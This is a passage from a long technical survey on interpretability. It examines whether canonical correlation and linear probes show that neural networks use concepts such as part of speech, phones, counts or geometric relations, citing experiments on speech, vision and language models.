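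The baseline was the models' own input vectors. In ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018, subtracting the baseline gave 0.20 bits of information about coarse parts of speech in the first recurrent layer and 0.16 in the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, so half of the apparent decline disappeared. For the grammatical relation between a word and the word it depends on, subtraction gave 0.99 and 0.81, and conditional probing gave 1.00 and 0.87. In RoBERTa, a transformer with 12 layers, subtraction suggested that information about parts of speech faded in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the information already available in the input vectors faded, while the rest persisted much deeper into the network. For named entities and sentiment, both methods gave the same pattern.

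In the layer-by-layer curves from the CCA studies, a falling correlation with part of speech may mean only that later layers encode less about word identity, while the information they encode from the sentence stays the same.

A positive conditional score does not prove that the information comes from context. A linear probe can use only what is linearly available in the input vectors. If a later layer rearranged the word vectors so that nouns and verbs were easier to separate, the score would be positive even if the layer used no other word in the sentence. Giving the probe one-hot word identity in addition to the input vectors would remove this ambiguity for words that occur in the probe's training data.

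### Predicting the activations from several concepts at once

In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen and colleagues use an encoding probe, a regression that predicts activations from many labelled features at once. They then remove one group of features, refit the regression and measure how much less of the variance in the activations it explains. This drop measures what the group contributes beyond the others, and the groups can be compared because each contribution is a share of the same variance.

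A comparison of speakers and phones shows why a common scale is useful. In wav2vec 2.0, an ordinary linear probe identified the speaker with 94.5 percent accuracy in the best layer and the phone with 70.3 percent, both averaged over classes. The two tasks differ in difficulty and number of classes, so the higher accuracy for speakers doesn't show that the model devotes more of its activity to them.

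For the encoding probe, Shen and colleagues sampled about 230,000 short frames of speech from audiobooks and about 180,000 pieces of words from the matching text. They used five groups of features:

- Acoustics: 25 measurements of the sound, such as loudness and pitch.
- Phonetics: the probability of each phone at that moment.
- Speaker: a one-hot code for the person reading.
- Syntax: part of speech, grammatical relation, depth in the sentence's tree, position in the sentence and sentence length.
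- Lexicon: fastText vectors, which have 100 numbers per word and ignore context.

The study used ridge regression, with the regularization strength chosen by cross-validation, and measured the unexplained variance (1 − R²) on held-out data. The models were wav2vec 2.0 as originally trained, two fine-tuned versions of it (one for speech recognition and one for speaker identification), and the text model BERT.

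In every layer of the original and speech-recognition versions, removing the speaker code increased the unexplained variance less than removing either acoustics or phonetics. So although the speaker was easier to identify than the phone, it explained less of the activity. The speaker code mattered even less after fine-tuning for speech recognition, which makes sense because the transcript should be the same whoever is talking.

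Fine-tuning for speaker identification had the opposite effect. In the top four layers, the full set of features explained most of the variance, but it explained almost none without the speaker code. Removing the acoustic or phonetic features made hardly any difference. An ordinary probe could still identify phones in these layers with accuracy well above the baseline, even though phones accounted for almost none of the variance.

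Part of the speaker label's contribution could itself come from recording conditions, because people who record audiobooks at home tend to use the same microphone in the same room. The 25 acoustic measurements do not rule this out, because each describes only an instant of sound, and a linear classifier identified the speaker from them only 6 percent of the time.

In BERT and both speech models, removing the word vectors from the regression increased the unexplained variance more than removing the syntactic features did. Removing the syntactic features still increased it in every case, even with the word vectors left in. Both increases were larger in BERT than in the speech models, and larger after fine-tuning for speech recognition than before it. Shen and colleagues conclude that the models encode syntactic information beyond what lexical features can explain.

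The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. First, the fastText vectors are an imperfect measure of word identity. A linear classifier could predict part of speech from them with only 63 percent accuracy, even though the word itself nearly determines its part of speech. The syntactic features may therefore be supplying word information that the fastText vectors lack, just as c still correlates with x at 0.67 when the measure of z is poor. Second, the syntactic group includes a word's position in the sentence. BERT adds a position vector to every input, so position alone would give the group a unique contribution even if the model encoded no grammar. A clearer test would control for one-hot word identity and remove only the part-of-speech labels.

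Removing a group of features leaves the regression with fewer inputs, so Shen and colleagues also tried shuffling the group instead, and got nearly the same results. The groups also differ in size. When Shen and colleagues compressed the word vectors from 100 numbers to 25, to match the acoustic group, the lexicon's contribution fell to about 57 percent of its original value on average, and with 10 numbers it fell to 29 percent. The ranking of different groups is therefore uncertain, and comparisons of the same group across models are more reliable.

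### What the input and the architecture supply

Some of a layer's correlation with a concept may come from the input. Phones differ in their frequencies, so even a random transformation of the sound will correlate somewhat with phone labels. Saphra and Lopez found that taggers trained on shuffled tags still correlated with a language model, probably for a similar reason.

Images that look alike tend to produce similar activations in any network, so even networks with random weights can appear to agree. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, measured how strong this effect can be. They made two scrambled copies of an image classifier by adding heavy random noise to its weights. In the first layer, the copies had a CKA similarity of 0.99 on a sample of 20 images, while the original classifier and a version fine-tuned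 on similar images scored 0.95.

To remove the influence of the input, Cui and colleagues computed the similarity between every pair of images twice, once from the raw pixels and once from the activations. They regressed the second set of similarities on the first and compared networks on the residuals. The score of the random copies fell to 0.43, while that of the related networks fell only to 0.72. In a larger test, they tried to pick out 50 pairs of trained networks from pairs that included random ones. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, ordinary CKA identified at most 28 percent of the trained pairs, and the corrected version identified all of them. In the deeper blocks, neither version identified more than a few.

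The simplest baseline for CCA with labels is to run the same analysis on an untrained network with the same architecture, as Huo and Dunbar did with a HuBERT with random weights. For text, another baseline is a bag of words, which records the words in a sentence but not their order. Shen and colleagues mention that in their earlier study, a comparison with this baseline suggested that the syntax they had decoded from speech models might come from information about words.

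Researchers usually compare the trained network's score with the baseline, or subtract one from the other. But subtraction can mislead, as Hewitt and colleagues found in ordinary probing, because the trained and untrained networks may contain different parts of the concept. Suppose each predicts half of the variance in a label. The difference in scores is 0 whether they predict the same half, in which case training has added nothing, or different halves, in which case it has added a lot. Partial CCA with the untrained activations as Z would distinguish these cases, but it requires a large sample. With 768 units and 7,800 phones, regression on the untrained layer would remove about 10 percent of the variance from any label by chance.

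### Common variance may belong to the concept

Controlling for a confound removes variance that either the confound or the concept could explain. The correlation that disappears may therefore reflect the concept, although researchers sometimes treat it as spurious.

Suppose every word in a language has exactly one part of speech, and a layer gives all nouns one activation vector and all verbs another. This layer represents only part of speech. Yet after controlling for word identity, its correlation with part of speech is 0, because the labels never vary within a word. Controlling for part of speech instead is more informative here, because it shows that word identity explains nothing more about the activations. In a layer that kept every word distinct, word identity would have a large unique part. Researchers should therefore report the unique part for word identity as well as the one for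 the concept.

The network may also have worked out the part of speech from the word. Word identity is then an earlier step in the computation, and controlling for it also removes the part-of-speech information that the network computed from it. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* (2025) notes that a confound and an intermediate step can produce the same correlations and require the same statistical test. Deciding which of the two a variable is requires knowledge of how the data or the network works.

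Lescroart, Stansbury and Gallant (2015) faced this problem in brain imaging, in *Fourier power, subjective distance, and object categories all provide plausible models*. Neuroscientists disagreed over whether certain visual areas represent simple patterns of light and dark, the distance to objects, or the kinds of object in a scene. The researchers recorded the brain activity of four people looking at 1,386 photographs and predicted it from a set of features for each explanation. All three sets predicted much the same variance, and none predicted much that the others did not. They concluded that there was no good basis for preferring any of the three explanations. They also avoided ridge regression, because its penalty makes the unique and shared variance harder to interpret. The same difficulty applies to the encoding probe in *Beyond Decodability*.

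When the data fit two explanations of the correlation equally well, a better regression cannot show which is correct. Researchers need inputs for which the explanations make different predictions, such as photographs of nearby buildings and distant animals. For part of speech, they need words that appear in different grammatical roles.

### Testing on inputs where the concepts come apart

In *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models* (2023), Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher examined networks trained to predict labelled concepts in image datasets, such as the colour of a bird's belly or the shape of its bill. Many of these labels occur together. In one example, the network still predicted three features of the bill with high confidence after the researchers had removed the bill from the photograph. It still predicted two of them when the whole head was removed.

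For each pair of concepts, Heidemann and colleagues divided the test images into those with both concepts or neither, and those with only one. For strongly correlated concepts, accuracy was lower on the images with only one. Ordinary test accuracy hides this drop because such images are rare when the correlation is high.

They then generated pictures of simple solids so they could set the correlation themselves. As they increased the correlation between a torus and an icosphere (a ball made of flat triangles) in the training images, accuracy for the torus remained high on a test set in which the two were independent. Accuracy for the icosphere fell once the correlation reached about 0.9, or at lower correlations when there was less training data. At a correlation of 1, the network recognised the torus 99.5 percent of the time and the icosphere 43 percent of the time, apparently because it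 had learned the easier shape and used it to predict the other. Giving more weight to training images with only one of the shapes raised accuracy for the icosphere from 93.4 to 97.0 percent at a correlation of 0.88.

CCA carries a similar risk, because it will fit its weights to whichever variable is easier to find in the layer. Researchers could easily apply the same test to part-of-speech labels by fitting the canonical weights on all words, then computing the correlation only for occurrences where a word does not have its most common tag. If the weights depend on word identity, they will tend to predict the wrong tag for these occurrences, and the correlation will drop sharply.

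Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, studied how correlation between concepts affects concept activation vectors, the directions that a linear classifier finds for a concept. They trained networks on pictures of coloured and textured shapes. When colour and shape were independent, the directions for "red" and "triangle" were not positively associated. When only triangles could be red, the directions were somewhat similar, and when red and triangle always occurred together, they were nearly the same. In the dataset where only triangles could be red, a standard test suggested that the network was sensitive to red when it identified striped triangles, although colour was irrelevant to the task.

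Nicolson and colleagues consider this sensitivity misleading, because the network correctly classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles. They are probably right, but perfect accuracy does not prove it. In that dataset anything red was a triangle, so a network could treat red as additional evidence for a triangle without making any mistakes. Testing the network on blue triangles and red squares would show whether it did.

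Even well-designed data can separate only the concepts that researchers thought to label. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo et al., 2026) illustrates this with a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by the distances to the North and South Poles. On the surface, moving closer to one pole means moving away from the other. The traveller has no concept of depth, but moving deeper into the Earth reduces both distances, which changes how the two familiar concepts relate.

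Parisini and colleagues look for missing concepts of this kind by comparing the labelled directions with directions that a second network learns without labels. They search for a direction whose relations to two labelled concepts contradict the relation between those concepts. In 50 simulations, their score was higher for a round Earth than for a flat one when they weighted each direction by its effect on the prediction task, but ordinary geometric similarity between directions did not distinguish the two.

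## If high-scoring layers do better on related tasks, does the network use the concept?

Word vectors and network layers that correlate more highly with a concept tend to give better results on tasks that need it, such as judging the sentiment of a review or transcribing speech. This is a good practical argument for CCA scores, but it does not show that the network itself uses the concept. In the main studies behind this argument, researchers trained a new model to do each task, and the new model's success may have little to do with what the original network does.

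### Word vectors

In *Correlation-based Intrinsic Evaluation of Word Vector Representations*, Tsvetkov, Faruqui and Dyer (2016) proposed using the first canonical correlation as a quick test of word vectors. Training a full language system on every candidate set of vectors is slow, so they wanted a score that would predict the system's performance. For Y, they used sense vectors covering about 4,200 words and part-of-speech vectors covering about 10,900, the same kinds of vectors that Pasad and colleagues later used for speech models.

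They scored 21 sets of word vectors, trained systems for five tasks on each set, and correlated the scores with the systems' performance. For comparison, they did the same with three older tests, which check whether words that people judge to be similar have similar vectors. The last column shows the highest correlation from these three tests.

| Task | Labels in Y | CCA score | Best similarity test |
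|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | senses | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| Topic of newsgroup posts | senses | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Metaphor detection | senses | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Sentence parsing | tags | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Sentence parsing | tags and senses | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Part-of-speech tagging | tags | 0.23 | 0.20 |

The CCA score predicted performance on sentiment and metaphor much better than the similarity tests did. On metaphor, though, an earlier measure called QVEC, which matches individual dimensions of the vectors with individual labels, did slightly better, at 0.75. The CCA score predicted performance on part-of-speech tagging poorly, even though the labels in Y were the tags the system had to predict. One possible reason is that the tagger was a recurrent network that reads the whole sentence, so it could often infer a tag from the context and may not have depended much on the vectors. Another is that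 the first canonical correlation reflects only the easiest contrast among the 45 tags, which all 21 sets may have captured about equally well.

Twenty-one cases are also few. If they were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about −0.22 to 0.60 for a correlation of 0.23, and from 0.83 to 0.97 for one of 0.93. The uncertainty is larger than that, because many of the sets came from variants of the same few methods. Still, an overlapping team found a similar pattern in a second test. In *Massively Multilingual Word Embeddings*, Ammar, Mulcaire and colleagues (2016) scored 17 sets of vectors for English, Italian and Danish, and found that the scores had a correlation of 0.90 with document classification and 0.27 with parsing.

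### Layers of speech models

Pasad, Shi and Livescu (2022), in *Comparative Layer-Wise Analysis of Self-Supervised Speech Models*, applied the same reasoning to layers. They computed projection-weighted CCA scores for eleven speech models, then tested small and large versions of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT on phone recognition, speech recognition and three tasks that involved identifying what the speaker of a command wanted done. For each task, they froze the speech model and trained a new model on the activations of one layer at a time.

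Layers with higher word scores usually did better. The rank correlation between score and performance, which compares only the order of the layers, averaged 0.90 over ten combinations of task and model. Pasad and colleagues compared this with a common alternative, in which the new model receives a weighted mixture of all layers and learns the weights during training. The rank correlation between these learned weights and performance averaged only 0.66. The weights may be a weak baseline, though, since *VARAN* (2025) cites another study in which such weights did not correlate with the layers' performance at all.

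For the spoken commands, the best-performing layer was always among the three with the highest word scores. For phone recognition and speech recognition, it was among the top six, which rules out only half the layers of a 12-layer model.

Layers 22 and 24 of the large wav2vec 2.0 were an exception. Their phone score was about 0.6, yet the speech recognition models trained on them never converged. Pasad and colleagues point out that performance depends on modelling and optimisation as well as on the representation. The failure may have occurred because CCA ignores how much the activations vary along a direction, while gradient descent learns slowly along directions with little variance. An exact solution could then find the phones in these layers even though a recurrent network failed to learn from them. Computing the share of each layer's variance that the phone labels explain would be a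 simple first check.

Pasad's thesis, *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?*, repeated the comparison with six models, including two versions of data2vec, and pooled the layers of all six. Projection-weighted CCA and the accuracy of a linear classifier tracked task performance more closely than CKA or mutual information did. Many layers from different models had equally high classifier accuracy but performed differently on the tasks, and CCA distinguished these layers better. Pasad warns that the experiments used only one kind of prediction model for each task.

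### General quality as an explanation

CCA scores and task accuracy can correlate across models because some models are better at everything. If each correlates at 0.9 with a model's general quality and they have nothing else in common, they will correlate with each other at 0.81, which is higher than the table's figures for topic and metaphor. The 0.93 for sentiment is harder to explain this way, because both would have to correlate with general quality at about 0.96.

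Current language models differ greatly in general quality. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed the scores of 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks and found that a single component accounted for 79.4 percent of the variance.

Research on image classifiers shows how misleading this can be. One measure in this field, the H-score, is supposed to predict how well a trained classifier will do on a new dataset after fine-tuning. *PACTran* (2022) gives its formula, which in the notation used here is

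H = tr(Σxx⁻¹ Σb)

where Σb is the covariance matrix of the class averages. For one-hot labels with the redundant column removed, Σb equals Σxy Σyy⁻¹ Σyx, the part of the activations' covariance that the labels predict. H is therefore the sum of the squared canonical correlations between the activations and the labels.

Singh, Hess and Vanschoren (2025), in *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric*, examined the benchmark that researchers usually use to test such measures, a set of eleven image classifiers and a handful of datasets. They scored each method on how well it ranked the classifiers, with 1 for a perfect ranking and extra weight on the best models. Over six datasets, the H-score averaged 0.55 and the best published measure averaged 0.57. A fixed ranking based mainly on network size averaged 0.91 without using the datasets. That score is somewhat inflated, because Singh and colleagues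 knew which networks usually won when they wrote the ranking, but it shows that a measure could do very well on this benchmark by detecting which networks are large. When they removed the largest networks, every measure fell below 0.6 on all but two datasets.

Agostinelli, Pándy and colleagues (2022), in *How stable are Transferability Metrics evaluations?*, compared 715,000 experimental set-ups and found that small changes, such as using different models or datasets, could change which measure looked best.

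Comparisons between the layers of one network have a similar weakness. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so twelve layers provide fewer than twelve independent cases. Any two properties that rise towards the middle of the network and then fall will also correlate, even if they are otherwise unrelated.

One way to test this is to check whether each score predicts the tasks it should. For the spoken commands, word scores predicted performance much better than phone scores did, which is hard to explain by general quality alone. But in the thesis, word scores also predicted phone recognition better, though one would expect phone scores to do so. Pasad attributes this mainly to data2vec. Within wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, phone scores correlated strongly with phone recognition.

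*Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing* (2022) found that, in text models, first-layer probe results for the depth of a sentence's grammatical tree explained significant variance in performance on every fine-tuning task. The paper warns against assuming that the layers that best predict fine-tuning performance are also the richest in linguistic knowledge.

### The new model replaces the network's own readout

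Even a perfect correlation between CCA scores and task performance would not show that the network uses the concept. A new classifier trained on layer 8 of a frozen 12-layer network would be just as accurate if researchers deleted layers 9 to 12. Its accuracy therefore cannot show whether those layers use the concept, ignore it or remove it.

We should also expect CCA to predict the performance of a new classifier, because both methods fit their weights to the labels. The network's own readout, however, has weights that were trained for a different purpose. If a linear classifier can extract a concept from a layer, the later layers probably could too, so the network could be using the concept. Finding out whether it does requires a test on the network's own output.

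The best layer for a new classifier is often not the best one for the network's original task. Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, trained linear probes for a range of linguistic tasks on each layer of several versions of ELMo. They then retrained the classifier for ELMo's original task, predicting neighbouring words. In the recurrent versions, higher layers were better for predicting words, but the first recurrent layer was usually best for the linguistic tasks, though sometimes only slightly. In the original ELMo, the average linguistic score was 79.1 in the first recurrent layer and 77.7 in the second.

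*Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) reports a similar difference between layers in more recent language models. The last layer was always best for predicting the next word, while an intermediate layer was best for predicting people's brain activity as they listened to language.

*Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent comparison and covers both text and images. It trained more than 144,000 linear probes on activations from different layers and from different components within each layer. The final layer's output, which a language model uses to predict the next word, was usually not the best input for a new classifier. In language models, a good default was a normalisation step about 60 percent of the way through the network.

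These results do not show that the network ignores the linguistic information in its middle layers. It might use a word's part of speech there to help predict the next word, and no longer need it by the last layer. A new classifier trained on the middle layers would do well whether or not the network uses this information.

### Choosing a layer for transfer

For transfer, meaning the reuse of a trained network for a new task, it doesn't matter whether the original network used the concept. At least for speech models, the evidence is good enough to choose layers by their scores. Someone who wants to train a small model on frozen activations can compute every layer's word score and try only the few highest-scoring layers. This takes far less computing than training a model on each layer, and it often doesn't reduce performance. In three of the four models that Pasad and colleagues tested, the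 best single layer did 4 to 9 percent better on speech recognition, in relative terms, than a learned mixture of all layers.

It is less clear how much CCA improves on a simple rule, such as always using the same depth. In language models, Odonnat and colleagues always used the same component at 60 percent depth. On average, this gave 86 percent of the improvement over the final layer that the best possible choice would have given. Pasad and colleagues compared CCA with learned weights but not with a fixed depth. The case for CCA would be stronger if it also outperformed a fixed depth on speech models, where the best layer varies with the training objective.

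The evidence is weaker when the whole network is fine-tuned rather than frozen. In *Investigating Transferability in Pretrained Language Models*, Tamkin, Singh and colleagues (2020) randomised the weights in some layers of BERT, then fine-tuned the network on three language tasks. Linear probes on the first six layers of the original BERT performed close to chance on these tasks, but keeping those layers and randomising the rest gave much better results than randomising every layer. Probe scores were a better guide to a layer's usefulness when there were only 500 fine-tuning examples, perhaps because the network then had less opportunity to change.

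In the thesis, Pasad found something similar in wav2vec 2.0, whose last layers have low phone and word scores. Pasad reasoned that these layers would be a poor starting point for speech recognition, and reset one to three of them to random weights before fine-tuning. With ten minutes of transcribed speech for fine-tuning, the reset reduced the percentage of words wrong on clean recordings from 49.0 to 44.1. With ten hours, the reduction was only from 11.3 to 10.9.

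## Can a network carry a concept it does not use?

A layer can carry a concept that has no effect on the network's output. Canonical correlation cannot show whether the output depends on the concept, because its calculation does not involve the readout.

### The same activations with different readouts

Suppose we keep a network's layers up to and including the one under study and replace all the later ones. The activations X and labels Y stay the same for every input, so the canonical correlations do too. But the new layers can compute a function of X that does not depend on the concept. More data, held-out scoring and controls for confounds cannot distinguish the two networks, because none of them involves the later layers.

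In the two-unit layer, h1 = z + e and h2 = e, where z is the concept, with variance 1, and e is noise with variance 100. A linear readout with weights w1 and w2 gives the output

y = w1h1 + w2h2 = w1z + (w1 + w2)e

| Readout | Output | Canonical correlation of the layer with z | Change in y when z rises by 1 | Share of output variance due to z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = h1 − h2 | z | 1 | 1 | 100% |
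| y = h1 | z + e | 1 | 1 | 1% |
| y = h2 | e | 1 | 0 | 0% |

When y = h2, the layer correlates perfectly with z, but the output does not depend on z. The readout's only input is unit 2, whose canonical weight of −1 is as large in magnitude as unit 1's. A readout can therefore rely on a heavily weighted unit without using the concept.

The canonical weights can also mislead researchers who edit the activations. Moving the activations in the direction (1, −1) lowers unit 2 and so changes the output, which makes it look as if the network uses z. But z affects only unit 1, so a real change in z moves the activations in the direction (1, 0) and leaves unit 2 and the output unchanged. The correction by Haufe and colleagues also gives the direction (1, 0).

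The output depends on z unless w1 is exactly 0, which would be a coincidence in most trained networks. But the dependence can be small. If both weights are 1, the output is z + 2e, and z accounts for 0.25 percent of its variance. In practice, the question is therefore usually how much the output depends on the concept, which the canonical correlation does not measure either.

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, found a similar case in a small autoencoder, a network that compresses its inputs and then reconstructs them. One output no longer responded to its feature, but a signal for the feature remained below the output's activation threshold. Restoring the output's bias, a single number in the readout, partly recovered detection of the feature. The representation stayed fixed, so the canonical correlation would have been the same before and after.

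*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) shows how much a network's activations can change while its function stays the same. The next layer can undo any invertible linear transformation of the activations. In networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, one can also add hidden units with any incoming weights, as long as their outgoing weights are zero. Such a unit could track a concept closely and raise the layer's canonical correlation without affecting the network's output.

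Braun and colleagues took a network that recognises handwritten digits and altered its hidden activations for 1,024 images until a plot of the activations looked like two elephants. The network's answers on the training set stayed the same.

### Would training remove an unused concept?

A high canonical correlation between a network's activations and a concept is evidence of use only to the extent that networks that use the concept tend to score higher than networks that do not. If trained networks carried only the concepts they use, a high score would be good evidence of use.

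Braun and colleagues work out when training would remove irrelevant information from a two-layer linear network. If the weights are the smallest that fit the training data optimally, the hidden layer discards every input direction the task does not need. It also discards irrelevant directions in the training inputs if the network must withstand small random changes to its weights. But neither good performance on new data nor resistance to input noise requires the hidden layer to discard anything.

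Training often includes a penalty on large weights, so the assumption has some support. But the theorem describes an exact optimum in a network with a single, fixed task, and real training stops well short of that. A language model also has to predict all kinds of text, and most concepts are relevant to some of it. A model that carries a concept may well use it for something, but not necessarily for the output a researcher has in mind.

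In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether networks encode a property that cannot help with their task. They trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For tense, they kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, which left about 70,000 training examples. They did the same for singular subjects and singular objects. For comparison, they trained identical networks on equally large samples in which the property varied.

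They then froze the networks and trained small nonlinear probes to recover each property from sentences in which it did vary. The words that carried the property differed between the probes' training and test data, so the probes could not succeed by memorising them. The table gives the probes' accuracy in percent, averaged over four network designs. Guessing would give 50 percent.

| Property | Pretrained word vectors, constant | Pretrained word vectors, varied | Random word vectors, constant | Random word vectors, varied |
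|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 81.1 | 81.7 | 62.2 | 62.5 |
| Subject number | 78.2 | 79.0 | 68.9 | 68.8 |
| Object number | 73.8 | 74.8 | 63.5 | 64.0 |

Accuracy was almost the same whether or not the property varied in training. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with, since accuracy was much lower when the vectors started out random. Even with random starting vectors, accuracy was clearly above chance and nearly the same in both conditions.

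The experiment shows that a property can be decoded from a network even if it did not help the network in training, but it does not show that the networks did not use the property. A network trained only on past-tense sentences had no reason either to rely on tense or to avoid relying on it, and its answers might change if the tense did. The filtering was also imperfect, because the automatic tense labels agreed with the standard ones only 89 percent of the time.

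A second experiment in the paper avoids both problems. The inputs were pairs of strings made of the letters a and b, and the right answer depended only on whether the two strings began with the same letter. In one version, Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter c at a random position in half the strings, so any dependence on c would have caused mistakes. A probe could still detect the c with accuracy well above chance.

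A concept may be decodable even from an untrained network. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, made pictures that varied in shape, colour and texture, and ran them through two standard image networks with random weights, which had not learned to use any of these features. A linear classifier could identify the colour perfectly from the upper layers. In another set of pictures, with large letters built from small ones, a linear classifier identified the large letter and the small letter each more than 60 percent of the time from the last convolutional layer of one network, compared with 4.3 percent for guessing.

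### Does limited capacity help?

If a layer had room only for what the task requires, carrying a concept would be strong evidence of use. Ravichander and colleagues varied the size of the network in the string experiment from 10 to 600 units. Accuracy on the task stayed about the same, but the irrelevant letter was harder to detect in smaller networks. Capacity therefore matters, but a layer in a large model often has thousands of units, so this result gives little reason to assume that such a layer carries only what the model uses.

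A network may not completely remove a feature it does not use, even when it has to fit many features into a small layer. In the autoencoder of Samanta and colleagues, features shared the same few dimensions, so an unused feature could interfere with the others. Training only the other outputs weakened the unused feature's contribution, even though the training objective did not refer to it. More flexible predictors could still detect traces of the feature.

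### Does growth during training show use?

A third possible assumption is that training strengthens only the concepts a network uses. Hermann and Lampinen found some support for this when they trained networks to recognise one feature of pictures. That feature became easier to decode than in the untrained network, unless it was already perfectly decodable. The other features became harder to decode but stayed above chance. The change in decodability was therefore more informative about use than the score itself.

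They also trained networks on pictures in which shape and colour always went together, so either was enough to give the right answer. Colour became almost perfectly decodable, while shape became less decodable in some layers than it had been before training. A concept that perfectly predicts the right answer can therefore become less decodable during training if another concept is easier to find.

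Growth in the size of activations along a direction is a less reliable sign that the network uses that direction. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) followed six Pythia language models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, through eight stages of training. By the first stage, a linear probe could already identify a target variable in controlled prompts almost perfectly. The typical size of activations along the probe's direction then grew by a factor of 2 in the smallest model and 57 in the largest.

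Pushing the activations along this direction had little effect on the models' answers. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training stage, the effect was no different from that of random pushes of the same size. Four of the other five effects were the opposite of what was expected, and the fifth had disappeared by the next stage.

Xun expresses the effect as a fraction of the activations' size along the direction. At the end of training, this fraction was about 0.1 percent in the two largest models. It is hard to interpret because it falls whenever the activations grow, even if the output is just as sensitive to them. Multiplying that sensitivity by the activations' size along the direction better indicates how much the direction contributes. For the largest model, this gives a contribution of about 0.005 to the margin between the scores of the right answer and the best alternative.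 That is still tiny, so the conclusion about this direction holds, although the experiment could not reliably measure effects this small in a model of that size.

But the largest model did learn to express the variable. By the end of training, its own answer scores separated the two values with an AUROC of 0.91 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). So the model probably used the variable in some form, but not along the direction the probe found. As the two-unit layer shows, the weights that best read out a concept need not point in the direction in which the concept moves the activations. The experiment is better evidence that the probe's weights can't be used to steer the model than that the model doesn't use the concept.

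*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model from Google. It uses a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into features, then compares the features that matter most to a truthfulness probe with those that matter most to the model. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12 percent. Removing features that were important to both changed the model's answer in up to 27 percent of cases, compared with 6 percent for the same number of features important only to the probe and 1 percent for random features. The model does seem to use information about truth, but much of what the probe uses has little effect on the model's answers.

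### Counting objects in images

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared what a probe could decode with what affected the output, at each layer and position. Their 12-layer vision transformer divides an image into square patches and keeps a set of activations for each patch, plus a set for the CLS token, an extra position that collects information about the whole image. They fine-tuned the network to count between 1 and 10 black shapes, until it made no mistakes on training or test images.

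The study measured influence by activation patching, which copies the activations at one position from one image into the network's processing of another. For example, one image contained shapes A and B, and the other contained only A. The study measured decodability by training linear probes to predict the total count from the activations at a single position.

| Position | Layers | Can a probe decode the count? | Does copying change the answer? |
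|---|---|---|---|
| Patch with a shape | middle | weakly | yes |
| Patch with a shape | final | over 90% accuracy | no |
| CLS token | middle | about 90% accuracy | no |
| CLS token | final | about 90% accuracy or more | yes |

The patches in the final layers are a real example of the readout y = h2. In a standard vision transformer, the classifier reads only the CLS token, so after the last attention layer nothing in the other patches can affect the answer, however accurately they encode the count. CCA on these patches would give a high correlation with the count, which the network does use, but no longer at these positions.

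The result for the CLS token in the middle layers is harder to interpret because later layers keep copying information from the patches into that token, and may have overwritten the transplanted count with the correct one. A concept can look unused at one position because the network has another copy elsewhere.

In the middle layers, copying the patch for shape A from the two-shape image into the one-shape image changed the answer from 1 to 2, although both images contained A. The patch must therefore have contained some information about the rest of its source image. That information was incomplete, since copying the shared shape's patch from a three-shape image into a one-shape image raised the answer to 2 but never to 3. Huang and Chang tested 20 pairs of images and found the same general pattern. All the results come from one small network and very simple pictures, but the network's perfect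 accuracy shows that it could count.

### Relations that language models encode but do not report

In larger models, the gap often appears as a difference between a probe's answers and the model's own. In *Decodable but Not Actionable*, Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026) tested eight language models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters on engineering sketches written as text, which gave the type and measurements of each line or curve. The models had to say which of seven geometric relations, such as parallel or tangent, held between two elements, or that none did.

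Linear probes on the models' activations scored between 0.68 and 0.73 on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives every relation equal weight. Guessing would score about 0.13. The models' own answers to the same questions scored between 0.03 and 0.34. Mistral-7B gave the same answer, "Coincident", 99.8 percent of the time. Correcting for such biases raised the models' scores only to between 0.14 and 0.38.

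The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the probes had learned from thousands of labelled examples and the models had seen none. To narrow this gap, Liang and colleagues fine-tuned three of the models on 400 examples. These models' scores rose from 0.09–0.14 to 0.64–0.70, slightly above those of probes trained on the same examples. The models could therefore learn to report the relations from few examples. However, fine-tuning can change the activations as well as the readout, so this result does not show that the original readout was the only problem.

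Much of the probes' success did not depend on what the models had learned. Probes on untrained copies of the models scored between 0.48 and 0.55, and a nonlinear classifier given only the sketches' measurements scored 0.70 when it had enough training data. Pretraining made the relations easier to read linearly, but the information was already in the input.

Activation patching in this study measured the effect on the probe, so it does not show whether the models use the relations. Restoring a shape's activations after adding noise often restored the probe's prediction, which shows that the probe depends on those activations. The researchers also tried to change the models' own answers by moving the activations from one relation towards another, but this worked no more consistently than moving them in random directions. The study therefore shows that the models did not express the relations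 when asked in this way. The models might still use the relations for something else, such as predicting the next line of a drawing file.

*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) similarly compares a probe's output with the model's yes-or-no answer from the same run, using questions about whether one thing causes another. It concludes that language models can encode causal direction without expressing it in their answers.

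### Concepts that a network uses despite a low correlation

According to *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026), being decodable is "necessary for a causal role, but not sufficient for one". It is true that being decodable is not sufficient, but it is not necessary either if "decodable" means decodable by a linear method such as CCA.

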